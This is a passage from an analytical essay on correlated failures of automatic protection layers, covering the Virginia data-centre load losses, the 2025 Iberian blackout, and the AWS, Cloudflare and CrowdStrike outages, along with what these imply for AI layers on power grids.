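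POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, gives much the same explanation. Savalia writes that no individual setting was wrong and that nobody had coordinated the two protection schemes. Utilities did not publish their reclosing sequences for these circuits, so data-centre engineers could not design around them. Savalia has an interest in this explanation because it puts part of the blame on utilities, but NERC also attributes most of the lost demand to the interaction between the reclosing and the counting.

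### Needless trips that happen together

The β in the earlier calculations measures how often backups fail at the same time by not acting. In Virginia the devices disconnected together when the grid needed them to stay connected. For the grid, each disconnection was a false trip, though the data centre's owner would count it as a success.

Suppose an area has 60 data centres of 50 MW each, and each one disconnects from the grid needlessly in 1% of voltage dips. If they do so independently, the grid loses an average of 30 MW of demand per dip, and the chance of losing 500 MW or more at once is about one in two billion. If all 60 have the same settings and receive the same voltage, the average is still 30 MW, but one dip in a hundred disconnects all 3,000 MW. Records of how often each site disconnects would look the same in both cases.

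Savalia thinks the real fleet is closer to the second case, because companies copied reference designs from campus to campus. But NERC found several kinds of response in 2024, and the sites with plain battery systems reconnected quickly. The fleet had some diversity, but not enough to prevent 1,260 MW from disconnecting at the same moment.

The 2024 loss did no serious harm. Frequency, which rises when generators produce more than customers use, went from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors, which raise voltage. NERC was more concerned about what would happen as data centres grew. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not of this much demand.

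### July 2026

On 17 February 2025, about 1,500 MW again left the grid in the area of the utility Dominion Energy. A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 a.m. a mechanical failure caused a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, and automatic protection correctly took the line out of service. Data centres then transferred 2,970 MW to backup power. PJM, which operates the high-voltage grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, reviewed the event with Dominion two weeks later.

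With so much demand gone, the lines carried less power and the voltage rose. A second group of data centres reacted to the high voltage by transferring another 1,099 MW to backup, without any further fault on the line. This second wave belongs wholly in the inequality's *c* term, because the first group's switch to backup caused the high voltage that triggered it.

The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM and Dominion give a total of approximately 3,800 MW. PJM's figure matches the 3,779 MW fall in demand across its whole system, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. PJM does not explain the 290 MW difference between this fall and the sum of the two waves. Some of the first group may have returned before the second left. Other customers' equipment may also have drawn slightly more power at the higher voltage, which would hide part of the loss in a system-wide total. Either would account for the difference,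 and neither affects the conclusion that this was the largest such transfer in PJM's history.

The second wave was 37% as large as the first, and PJM reports no third. A chain reaction dies out when each step is much smaller than the last. This was partly luck, because the ratio between steps depends on how many data centres have high-voltage limits just above the normal range, which nobody planned.

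PJM describes large swings in voltage and frequency, although its summary gives no peak values. If frequency had risen in proportion to the 2024 event, it would have reached about 60.12 Hz, but the grid's response varies with the hour and with which generators are running. Operators cut generation and used other equipment to lower the voltage. They brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC's standards allow. PJM found no significant effect on reliability.

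Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, names poor voltage ride-through, the ability to stay connected to the grid during a brief disturbance, as the likely cause. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said more bluntly that the data centres were "too sensitive" and that a normally cleared fault should not have made them disconnect. Savalia, writing about 2024, had rejected that description and blamed poor coordination instead. The two explanations may fit different events. PJM mentions only one fault in July 2026, and if the voltage dipped only once, a counter that triggers after three dips cannot explain the first wave of disconnections. In that case, better coordination with reclosing would have helped little, and the sites would have needed wider limits.

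Grid operators had faced this problem before on the supply side, when owners of wind and solar plants set their equipment to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for such plants in 2019. Savalia notes that mandatory standards eventually replaced the voluntary guidance, and expects the same for data centres.

### Ride-through rules

On 4 May 2026, NERC (2026) had issued a Level 3 alert, its highest tier, to every organisation that had large computing loads, expected them within two years or could feasibly receive a request to connect one. According to Savalia, planners should collect the settings of the backup supplies and ask when, and how fast, each site would return to the grid. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC assessed 33,282 MW of operating data centres,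 and that grid models could not predict how 25,504 MW of it, or 77%, would behave in a disturbance. Responses to the alert were due on 3 August, twelve days after the July event.

When planners have no reliable settings for a site, the Texas grid operator ERCOT tells them to model it as leaving the grid, and not returning during the simulation, if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds or more. Every dip on 10 July 2024 was deeper and longer than that, so a planner using this assumption would have predicted that all the data centres nearby would leave at the first dip. Most of the lasting loss actually came at the third. The assumption gives a cautious estimate of the size of the loss, but it would have completely hidden the role of reclosing.

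On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for these loads. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center* (2026) explains that the order made NERC's voluntary schedule legally binding, with a filing due by 31 December 2026. FERC (2026) also expected rules for registering the loads' operators by that date and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.

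NERC (2026) drafted three new standards covering connection studies and modelling data, communication during operation, and protection coordination with disturbance monitoring. *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026) reported that NERC's voters approved them in October. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the standards, as then written, would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or above.

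Patel (2026) reported on 2 December, in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, that NERC had submitted its proposal to FERC in November. That was ahead of the deadline, though it is less clear whether NERC submitted the registration rules at the same time. The first-phase standards do not set minimum ride-through limits. At PJM's August meeting, Wharton said he expected those in 2027.

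Without waiting for them, PJM filed its own ride-through provisions with FERC on 16 November, citing the July event, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), presented in September, proposed that a data centre could reduce its consumption during a voltage dip covered by the rules, but would have to return to more than 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering to between 90% and 110% of normal.

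Egan and Choi also describe Dominion's own rule, which requires large new customers to show that they can ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. This requirement closely matches the sequence of July 2024. A customer with a three-dip counter would fail it unless the attempts were spread over several minutes.

All of these rules apply only slowly to existing data centres, including those that left the grid in July 2026. The Texas rules, in force since August 2026, exempt, among others, sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) puts sites with agreements before November 2026 under separate transition terms.

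Wider limits also have drawbacks for owners. Savalia acknowledges that riding through lets a disturbance travel further into the building, and that some installed equipment cannot ride through at all. For a single data centre, a needless transfer to batteries does almost no harm, while a missed one could crash its servers, so an owner weighing only those two outcomes would choose very sensitive settings. The ride-through rules effectively make owners accept a few more missed transfers so that the grid suffers fewer needless ones. The Data Center Coalition, which represents developers, asked NERC to respect the equipment's technical limits and not to single out one industry.

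### Twenty-four seconds in Iberia

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Power returned in Portugal after about twelve hours and in Spain after almost sixteen. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by two people from unaffected grid operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the panel's findings, calls the outage the first blackout in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

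Voltage on a transmission grid depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Voltage rises where equipment supplies more reactive power than other equipment absorbs. Lightly loaded lines supply it, so voltage tends to climb when lines carry little power. Grid operators counter this partly with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, and partly by relying on power stations to absorb it.

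The voltage in Spain had begun to vary significantly at about 10:30 that morning. Later, power and voltage started to oscillate across the grid. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol, which damped the oscillations but reduced the load on the lines. This raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also had to disconnect some shunt reactors because of low voltage during the oscillations, and by 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. The rest had to be switched by hand, and operators did not have time. The measures against oscillations and low voltage had thus increased the danger of high voltage before any protective device had disconnected a power station.

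| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects around Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

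The plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and pushed more plants over their limits. The three losses totaled 2,010 MW, about 8% of Spain's demand. The European grid holds reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so it could have covered these losses if a shortage of generation had been the only problem.

The mechanism resembles the second wave in Virginia, except that power stations disconnected instead of data centres. In Virginia the second loss was about a third of the first, whereas in Spain each loss was larger than the one before. The first two Spanish losses were nineteen seconds apart, but the third came only about one second after the second, too little time for an operator to act. The grid became tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense, only after it had become unstable.

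### Why load shedding did not stop it

Spain and Portugal both had automatic load shedding, a layer meant to prevent this kind of collapse. When generators fail, demand exceeds supply and frequency falls. Relays respond to the low frequency by cutting off blocks of customers until supply and demand balance again. Frequency fell in Iberia, and the relays acted. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that the shedding on its own network had activated correctly, but it lacked the information to judge the shedding on local networks.

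Cutting off customers corrects a shortage of power but does not lower the voltage, and high voltage kept disconnecting the power stations. The relays were therefore addressing a consequence of the collapse. They also acted late, since the three large losses had already happened when the frequency dropped.

Load shedding may have raised the voltage further. Disconnecting customers removes equipment that absorbs reactive power and leaves lines more lightly loaded, and both effects raise the voltage. The Virginia event shows how strong this can be: the loss of 2,970 MW of demand raised the voltage enough to disconnect another 1,099 MW. ENTSO-E's diagram of causes includes a late loss of reactive absorption by both demand and generators. But ENTSO-E's presentation does not single out load shedding as the reason for that loss, and attributes the failure of load shedding only to the blackout's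 "overvoltage nature". It is therefore reasonable to infer from the physics that shedding made matters worse, but the presentation gives no figure to support this.

Even if the inference is right, the effect probably made little difference to the outcome, because Iberia was already losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. The case is more useful as a warning that a layer responding to one measurement can work as specified and still worsen a type of disturbance its designers did not plan for. ENTSO-E recommends updating these defence plans to account for fast voltage changes.

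### Power stations that disconnected early

Overvoltage protection exists because excessive voltage destroys insulation and transformers. Whether it did harm in Spain depends on whether it acted too soon. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. The margin between an acceptable voltage and a permitted disconnection was therefore at most 5 kV, a little over 1%, and at some plants it was zero.

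A plant could therefore comply with its limit and still contribute to the cascade. ENTSO-E's panel also found that many protection settings diverged from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Its presentation does not identify the plants or how much of the 2,010 MW was due to settings that violated the requirements. Red Eléctrica's recommendations are consistent with these findings and include a review of protection on the lines that collect power from several plants, to prevent "future incorrect" disconnections.

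Early evidence on individual trips was limited. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes two trips from the panel's interim report of October 2025. The grid voltage at the time of one trip was 435.4 kV, barely above the operating limit, but the loss of generation might already have affected the reading. The panel did not then know the reason for either trip. A few kilovolts decide whether a disconnection was legitimate, so it matters when and where the voltage was measured.

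Red Eléctrica also had a stake in the answer, because it was responsible for keeping the voltage in range and incorrect disconnections by other companies would shift much of the blame away from it. The 49-member panel included one Red Eléctrica employee and regulators from a dozen countries, and it explicitly left liability to the authorities. The panel found no single root cause, which is believable for this blackout but is also a conclusion that 49 people from many interested organisations could agree on.

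Iberia is not evidence for Sagan's argument about overcompensation. Spain's 435 kV operating limit looks like overcompensation because operators were running closer to the point at which equipment disconnects, but the panel's findings do not show that planners accepted the limit because they trusted the protection. Cheaper or more convenient operation could explain the limit just as well.

### Too little automation of another kind

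The same investigation contains the best argument against blaming automatic layers for the blackout. Most wind and solar plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, meaning they absorbed reactive power in a set proportion to the electricity they produced. A plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power at an output of 100 units absorbs only 10 when its output falls to 50, whatever the grid voltage. Rapid cuts in output therefore raised the voltage, and the plants did nothing to counter a rise from any other cause.

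Modern wind and solar plants can instead adjust the reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the power industry, says that Spain had required plants to have this capability for many years but had not used it. The operator planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025, several months after the blackout. EPRI adds that solar plants on local networks had left the 400 kV grid very lightly loaded, which made the lack of this control matter more.

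Conventional power stations did not make up for it. Their reactive power had to match a reference value at least 75% of the time, but the rules did not specify how quickly they should respond to changes, and a station that missed the target faced no financial consequence. Some stations did not meet the requirement. The shunt reactors could have helped if they had switched automatically.

The blackout involved two kinds of automation with opposite effects. Continuous voltage control, which constantly makes small corrections, was mostly missing. Overvoltage protection did harm because it leaves a plant connected until the voltage crosses a limit, then disconnects it entirely, so the plant stops absorbing reactive power. Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, blamed voltage control and said that renewables were not the problem, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused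 Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

The lack of voltage control probably mattered more than the disconnection limits. Raising every limit would have kept plants on the grid for longer, but nothing was bringing down the rising voltage, so equipment might eventually have burned out instead. Good voltage control might have kept the voltage from reaching the limits. However, nobody can rerun the event to test this judgement, and higher limits might have given operators the minutes they needed to reconnect their reactors by hand.

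In the inequality, voltage control reduces *d*, the rate of dangerous events, while overvoltage protection guards each plant against the events that remain but adds to *c* for the grid as a whole. Counting both simply as automatic layers would obscure that Iberia had too little voltage control and too much overvoltage protection. Red Eléctrica recommends reviewing the protection and expanding voltage control, including through a service in which every power station supplies dynamic voltage control and more equipment for controlling voltage continuously.

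### Replacing a setting with a trained model

These events apply to AI layers by analogy, and the analogy is stronger for some features than for others. The most direct parallel is with devices that many owners buy from the same suppliers. If a vendor sold sixty data centres the same trained model to decide when to switch to backup power, the sites would probably respond to the same voltage dip in the same way, as sites with identical counters do. An update to the model could also change how all sixty behave on the same day, whereas engineers have to alter the settings on older equipment site by site.

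Coordination would also be harder with a trained model. Once NERC had the data centres' settings, it could see that a limit of three voltage dips in a minute conflicted with a line that recloses three times. A trained model may have no such limit to record. An engineer could still run recorded disturbances through the model to see when it disconnects. NERC's published timings from July 2024 would make a good first test, but passing it would be little evidence of how the model would respond to sequences that nobody had recorded.

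A model might do better than the counter, because it could learn to tell a routine reclosing sequence from a failing supply by the timing of the dips. But if its developers rewarded it only for keeping the servers running, it would probably learn to disconnect early, since disconnecting does the data centre so little harm. The harm to the grid would not appear in any single site's training data. Developers could add a penalty for unnecessary disconnections, but they would have to agree on its size with the grid operator, much as regulators are now negotiating fixed ride-through settings.

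An AI layer that only advises can help only if operators have time to act. Nobody had any warning of the Virginia events, and in Spain only 24 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and separation from France, too little time for an alarm to be useful. But the voltage had been varying for two hours before that, and more than 40% of the reactor capacity was unconnected when the blackout began. Software that detected the danger at noon might have prompted operators to act while manual switching was still fast enough. It would also have had to account for the oscillations, which had given operators a reason to disconnect those reactors.

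Like the nuclear case histories, these investigations began because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how many outages the counters, the reclosing and the overvoltage limits had prevented. Measuring how often relays err requires utilities' operating records.

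## Investigations of outages at Amazon, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike

Companies that run large computer networks also rely on automatic layers, and several of their worst recent outages began in those layers. An outside panel investigated the Iberian blackout, but usually only the company responsible investigates a network outage. These companies tend to describe in detail how a layer broke, but much less often report how many times it had worked. Of the layers that failed in the three large outages at Amazon, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, only Cloudflare's used machine learning.

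### Three Enactors and one address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Many of its services depend on one of its databases, DynamoDB. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. DNS returns the addresses of machines called load balancers, which spread requests across many servers. Load balancers break and AWS keeps adding new ones, so software has to keep the address records up to date.

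AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two kinds of program in this software. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a new plan, which lists the ones to use and the share of traffic each should receive. Enactors write the plan into the DNS records. AWS runs three Enactors in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one fails. Each Enactor picks up a new plan, checks that it is newer than the last one applied, and works through the records one by one.

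On the night of 19 October 2025, two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor began applying a plan but met unusually long delays and had to keep retrying.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of these to every record.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for northern Virginia and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result of that check was now out of date.
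4. The faster Enactor had meanwhile begun its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in use, and this removed every address from the record.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's address got an empty answer. The deletion had also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept all three Enactors from applying a new plan, so engineers had to step in manually. They identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and had restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

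The accident required more than one Enactor, because a single Enactor that finished each plan before starting the next could not have written an old plan over a newer one. The backups were therefore part of the cause, much as an extra engine is when it explodes, and the outage belongs in the inequality's *c* term. The three Enactors ran in separate places, and AWS describes them as fully independent, but they all wrote to the same records, and each could delete a plan that another was using.

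The outage doesn't prove that one Enactor would have been safer than three. If a lone Enactor had stopped, the records would have gone out of date until engineers noticed and restarted it. They would probably have had some time, because an old list of addresses usually keeps working for a while. AWS does not report how often one Enactor had covered for another, so nobody outside the company can properly compare the two designs. The comparison may not matter much, because three Enactors that each checked a plan's age at the moment of writing would have kept the benefit of redundancy and avoided this accident.

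Nothing in AWS's account suggests that any of this automation used machine learning. A trained model in place of the Planner might have written better plans, but the Enactors could have deleted them in the same way.

### Health checks that removed healthy machines

Restoring DynamoDB did not end the outage. AWS's virtual computers run on physical servers, and a management system holds a lease on each server, which it renews every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the night. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Retrying normally protects a system against a lost request, but here it helped keep the system overloaded. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management system's machines,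 and all the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

The delay left a backlog of network settings for newly started computers, which caused another safeguard to remove healthy machines. AWS's Network Load Balancer service has a health-checking subsystem that regularly tests the service's machines and removes any that fail. That morning it began testing new computers before their network settings had arrived. Healthy machines alternately failed and passed the test, so the subsystem kept removing them and putting them back.

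This switching overloaded the health checks. Slow checks triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic away from a whole group of data centres when the group appears to be failing. Some customers' applications then had too little capacity left for their traffic. Failed checks also caused AWS to shut down machines belonging to Lambda, its service for running short programs, while it was still restricting the launch of replacements.

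At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off automatic failover, which returned the healthy machines to service and ended the connection errors. They left it off for about four and a half hours. No group of data centres actually failed during that time, but if one had, there would have been no automatic response.

These were false trips, and they happened at the same time because many of the new machines lacked the same thing. The rate of false removals measured on ordinary days would not have predicted them. As in Virginia, the layer's errors depended on the state of the network around it.

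A smaller failure that night involved the arbitration problem of how a backup decides that something has broken. AWS's support site moved to another region as designed, but a subsystem holding account data then began giving invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Its designers had arranged for the site to bypass the subsystem if it failed to answer, but had not allowed for wrong answers, which are much harder to detect than no answer.

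### A bot detector and two proxies

Cloudflare's machines sit between websites and their visitors. A program called a proxy receives each request, applies security checks and passes legitimate traffic on. One of the checks, Bot Management, uses a trained model to score how likely a request is to come from an automated program. Site owners can write rules that block requests based on the score, so this AI layer only provides information for some customers but triggers blocking for others.

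The model reads a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so that the detector can keep up with new kinds of bot. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query did not specify which part of the database to read, and after the change it returned duplicate entries.

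Cloudflare (2025) puts the normal number of features at about 60 and the proxy's maximum at 200. The new file exceeded this limit, which was itself a precaution, partly to stop any one module from using too much memory. Cloudflare writes that the file had doubled in size, which does not quite fit, because twice 60 is only 120.

At the time, Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy, FL, to a rewritten one, FL2. Both received the oversized file, with different results:

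| | New proxy (FL2) | Old proxy (FL) |
|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Crashed on the oversized file | Kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero |
| Sites that blocked bots | Error pages | Blocked many real visitors as bots |
| Sites that did not use bot scores | Error pages if their traffic passed through the bot module | No effect |

For most site owners, the old proxy's failure was milder. It was also harder to notice, because a site that wrongly turns visitors away may simply appear to have little traffic. A grid's anomaly detector that failed like the new proxy would stop the control room's software, and one that failed like the old proxy would flag every reading. Operators would probably recognise either failure within minutes, but they might not notice for months if the detector stopped flagging anything.

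The first errors appeared at 11:28, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers were not confident of the cause until 13:37, partly because they suspected an attack. Cloudflare was updating its database machine by machine, so some of the five-minute files were good and others bad. As a result, the network failed, recovered and failed again, a pattern internal errors rarely cause. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time, and there had been a recent run of very large attacks on the internet.

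In 1980 NORAD's officers had independent sensors that contradicted a false alarm, but at Cloudflare an independent system appeared, by coincidence, to confirm a false explanation. Independent sources can agree by chance, and engineers who expect an attack may find the agreement convincing.

### How much the model had to do with it

A bad prediction by the model did not cause the outage. An ordinary list of blocked addresses could have done as much damage if it had been distributed through the same channel to a program with the same kind of limit. Cloudflare's later descriptions call the trigger an update to its classifier, which makes the model sound more responsible than the original account does.

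A trained model that faces attackers needs constant updating, which raises the risk of an outage. Cloudflare's detector receives a new file every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the proxy, there would be roughly a 10% chance of an outage every year. The files' risks are not really independent, since a single database change caused the bad files in November, but each update is an opportunity for an earlier mistake to reach the live network. A relay whose settings stay the same for years has far fewer such opportunities. Utilities would presumably retrain a control-room model much less often than Cloudflare updates its detector, so this risk should be smaller on a grid.

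### The kill switch of December 2025

On 5 December another Cloudflare outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. It also began with a security measure. Engineers were changing Cloudflare's firewall to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. They released the change gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle it. Since the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, they decided to turn it off.

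Cloudflare engineers disabled the rule with a kill switch, a control for quickly turning off a rule that misbehaves. Cloudflare (2025) reports that they had used it several times before to contain incidents and that they followed the written procedure. But they had never used it on a rule that started another set of rules. The proxy correctly skipped the rule, then tried to read its results, which did not exist. This bug had been there for many years. The kill switch used a system that sends changes to every server within seconds, so the errors began almost everywhere at once.

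The December outage therefore had nothing to do with machine learning. In both the November and December outages, engineers were updating a security layer, and the change reached the whole network before anyone could see its effect. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's repair plan, names this instant release as the main thing the two outages had in common. It adds that in both cases security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. It also says that customers without an active session could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard in November because the login page used another Cloudflare security product that was down.

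Surfing Complexity's blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends kill switches, because systems will eventually behave in ways nobody expected and engineers will then need as many ways as possible to change what the software is doing. This seems right, and the earlier incidents that the switch helped contain support it. But engineers use kill switches rarely and often under pressure, and each use may involve a case that nobody has tried.

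The old proxy failed in December, but the new one did not, because programmers had rewritten the faulty code in Rust, a language that rules out that kind of error. The new proxy, which is written in Rust, had crashed in November, and Cloudflare's engineers had reduced the damage by moving two internal systems back to the old proxy at 13:05. Completing the move to the new proxy removes an old program with old bugs, but it also removes the only different proxy to fall back on. Cloudflare had not built the two proxies as backups for each other, and keeping both indefinitely would mean maintaining and testing both.

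### How an update to a security layer disabled Windows machines

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. The program on each machine, called a sensor, loads early during startup and runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. There it can monitor nearly everything on the computer and is hard for an attacker to disable, but a serious error in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

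CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage of 19 July 2024 to a mismatch in a new kind of detection added to the company's sensor that February. The file that defined it listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because CrowdStrike's rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July engineers released a rule that specified a value for that input. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list, reached an invalid memory address, and crashed Windows.

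CrowdStrike had several checks that might have caught the mismatch:

- The automated tests used 12 cases, and all of them accepted anything in the 21st position.
- A stress test of the new detection type used a rule that matched any possible value, so it passed.
- Several earlier rules of the same type had worked on customers' machines, but they too ignored the 21st input.
- A program called the Content Validator examined the faulty rule and approved it, because it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs.

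The checks failed together because three of them never tested the broken part and the Validator relied on the same wrong number as the file it was checking. More tests of the same kind would have added little. A single test that ran the actual rule on an actual sensor would probably have been enough, and CrowdStrike has since introduced one for every new rule.

CrowdStrike sent the rule to all its customers in one session. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the rule affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. Airlines and broadcasters depended on many of them, and ABC News' *CrowdStrike executive apologizes to Congress for July global tech outage* describes grounded flights and television channels off the air. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*,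 they do not use the file that carried the rule. Diversity therefore gave some protection to organisations that used Windows alongside Linux or macOS, whether or not they had planned for it.

CrowdStrike's staff and customers had to repair many machines by hand at first. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

According to CrowdStrike, machine learning played no part in the failure. Falcon contains trained models, and the company advertises it as AI-powered, but its engineers wrote this rule themselves, and the report calls such rules "behavioral heuristics", separate from the AI. When the chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security asked whether AI had decided to launch the update, CrowdStrike's witness, Adam Meyers, answered that it "was not responsible for making any decision". The committee's *ICYMI* (2024) records the exchange. CrowdStrike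 had a reason to deny that its AI was involved, but it also published the memory record of a crashed machine, which shows 20 valid entries followed by an invalid one. That is hard to reconcile with any explanation involving a model.

The committee also pressed Meyers on whether security software needs to be in the kernel. He called kernel access the industry standard and the most effective way to see attacks and prevent tampering, but did not claim it was the only way. The disagreement is about the size of two terms in the inequality. Kernel access lowers *s*, because the sensor catches attacks that a program outside the kernel would miss, but it also makes each of the sensor's own mistakes more damaging. Anyone deciding how deeply to connect an AI layer to a grid's control system faces the same trade-off.

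### What the remedies add

Some of the companies' remedies only correct a fault. CrowdStrike supplied the missing input and stopped the sensor from reading past the end of its list. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the race between them. These corrections add almost no new ways to fail. Other remedies add new safeguards, each with its own trade-off between missed and false trips.

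AWS is adding what it calls a velocity control, which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Suppose a load balancer uses 30 machines and may remove at most ten. If the health checks are wrong about 20 of them, at least 20 healthy machines stay in service, which may be enough. If 20 machines really are dead, ten of them stay in service beside the ten healthy ones, and half of all requests fail. The limit makes sense if a faulty check is the more likely explanation when most machines seem to fail at once. This assumption would be more dangerous on a grid, since a storm can take out many lines in an afternoon.

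Both Cloudflare and CrowdStrike now release updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines and stopping if something goes wrong. This may be the most valuable of the changes, because identical machines fail together when they all receive the same update at once, and a staged release makes them temporarily different. If CrowdStrike had first sent its July 2024 update to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed before it could stop the release. The faulty rule crashed a machine the next time a particular routine event occurred, so even a short wait would have revealed it, but a fault that takes weeks to appear would pass through every stage.

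Staged release also delays protection. If an update takes a day to reach the last group, that group always gets its defenses against new attacks a day late. According to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025), customers can now choose their own schedule or stay on a fixed version. This makes some machines safer from bad updates but more exposed to new attacks. Cloudflare's system can also undo a release automatically, and the company acknowledges that some services may set their error tolerance so low that it produces false signals. If the system wrongly reversed 2% of 50 releases a week, engineers would lose one good update every week, and if that update were a security fix, machines would be left without its protection.

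Another group of remedies governs what software does when a layer fails. After its November outage, Cloudflare decided that if the proxy cannot read a new file, it should keep using the old one, and if there is no old one, it should usually let traffic through. *Code Orange*, Cloudflare's 2026 report on the finished programme, calls these "fail stale" and "fail open". For a bot detector, both are better than an outage. But letting traffic through replaces a false trip with a missed one, and an attacker who could break the detector could then get past it. CrowdStrike's sensor can now detect repeated crashes and automatically put the computer into safe mode, which raises a similar worry.

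After its November outage, Cloudflare promised more kill switches. Just over two weeks later, an existing switch that was years old set off the December outage, which showed that such switches need testing on every type of rule they might have to disable. Cloudflare later created backup ways for staff to reach 18 key services during an emergency, and in April 2026 it held a drill with more than 200 people, a kind of testing the December switch had not had.

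One of the remedies is an AI layer that reviews every change to Cloudflare's code against the company's engineering standards, which it has written down as short rules. If the software finds a possible violation, people must carry out additional reviews. The company claims that the rules would have stopped the November and December outages before release. This is plausible, since both bugs involved simple patterns that a reviewer can look for, but Cloudflare wrote the rules after the outages, so catching those bugs would not show that the rules can catch others. Cloudflare does not report how many faults the AI reviewer finds or misses, or whether engineers read one another's code less carefully now that software reads it too, as Sagan's argument would predict.

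### An outage caused by a remedy

On 20 February 2026 Cloudflare's repair programme itself caused an outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to the rest of the internet in blocks called prefixes. Staff used to remove these prefixes by hand when a customer asked. Cloudflare considered such manual steps risky, so it automated this one as part of the programme.

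The new task was supposed to ask a database for the prefixes awaiting deletion. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task left blank a value the database expected, so the database returned every prefix. The task began deleting them all, and withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes in 50 minutes before an engineer shut it down. At that pace, withdrawing the rest would have taken nearly two and a half more hours. Most customers could restore their own service, but engineers had to restore about 300 prefixes manually.

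Someone removing prefixes by hand might well have made mistakes more often, but each mistake would probably have affected one customer. Cloudflare does not give the figures needed to judge whether those frequent small errors would have been worse than one rare large one. The damage stayed limited because the task worked through the list gradually. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker to stop any process from withdrawing prefixes too fast, which adds a safeguard against automation that itself replaced manual work. Cloudflare also reports that an automated routing error leaked some routes from its Miami data centre on 22 January 2026. Neither incident involved machine learning.

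### AI that repairs faults

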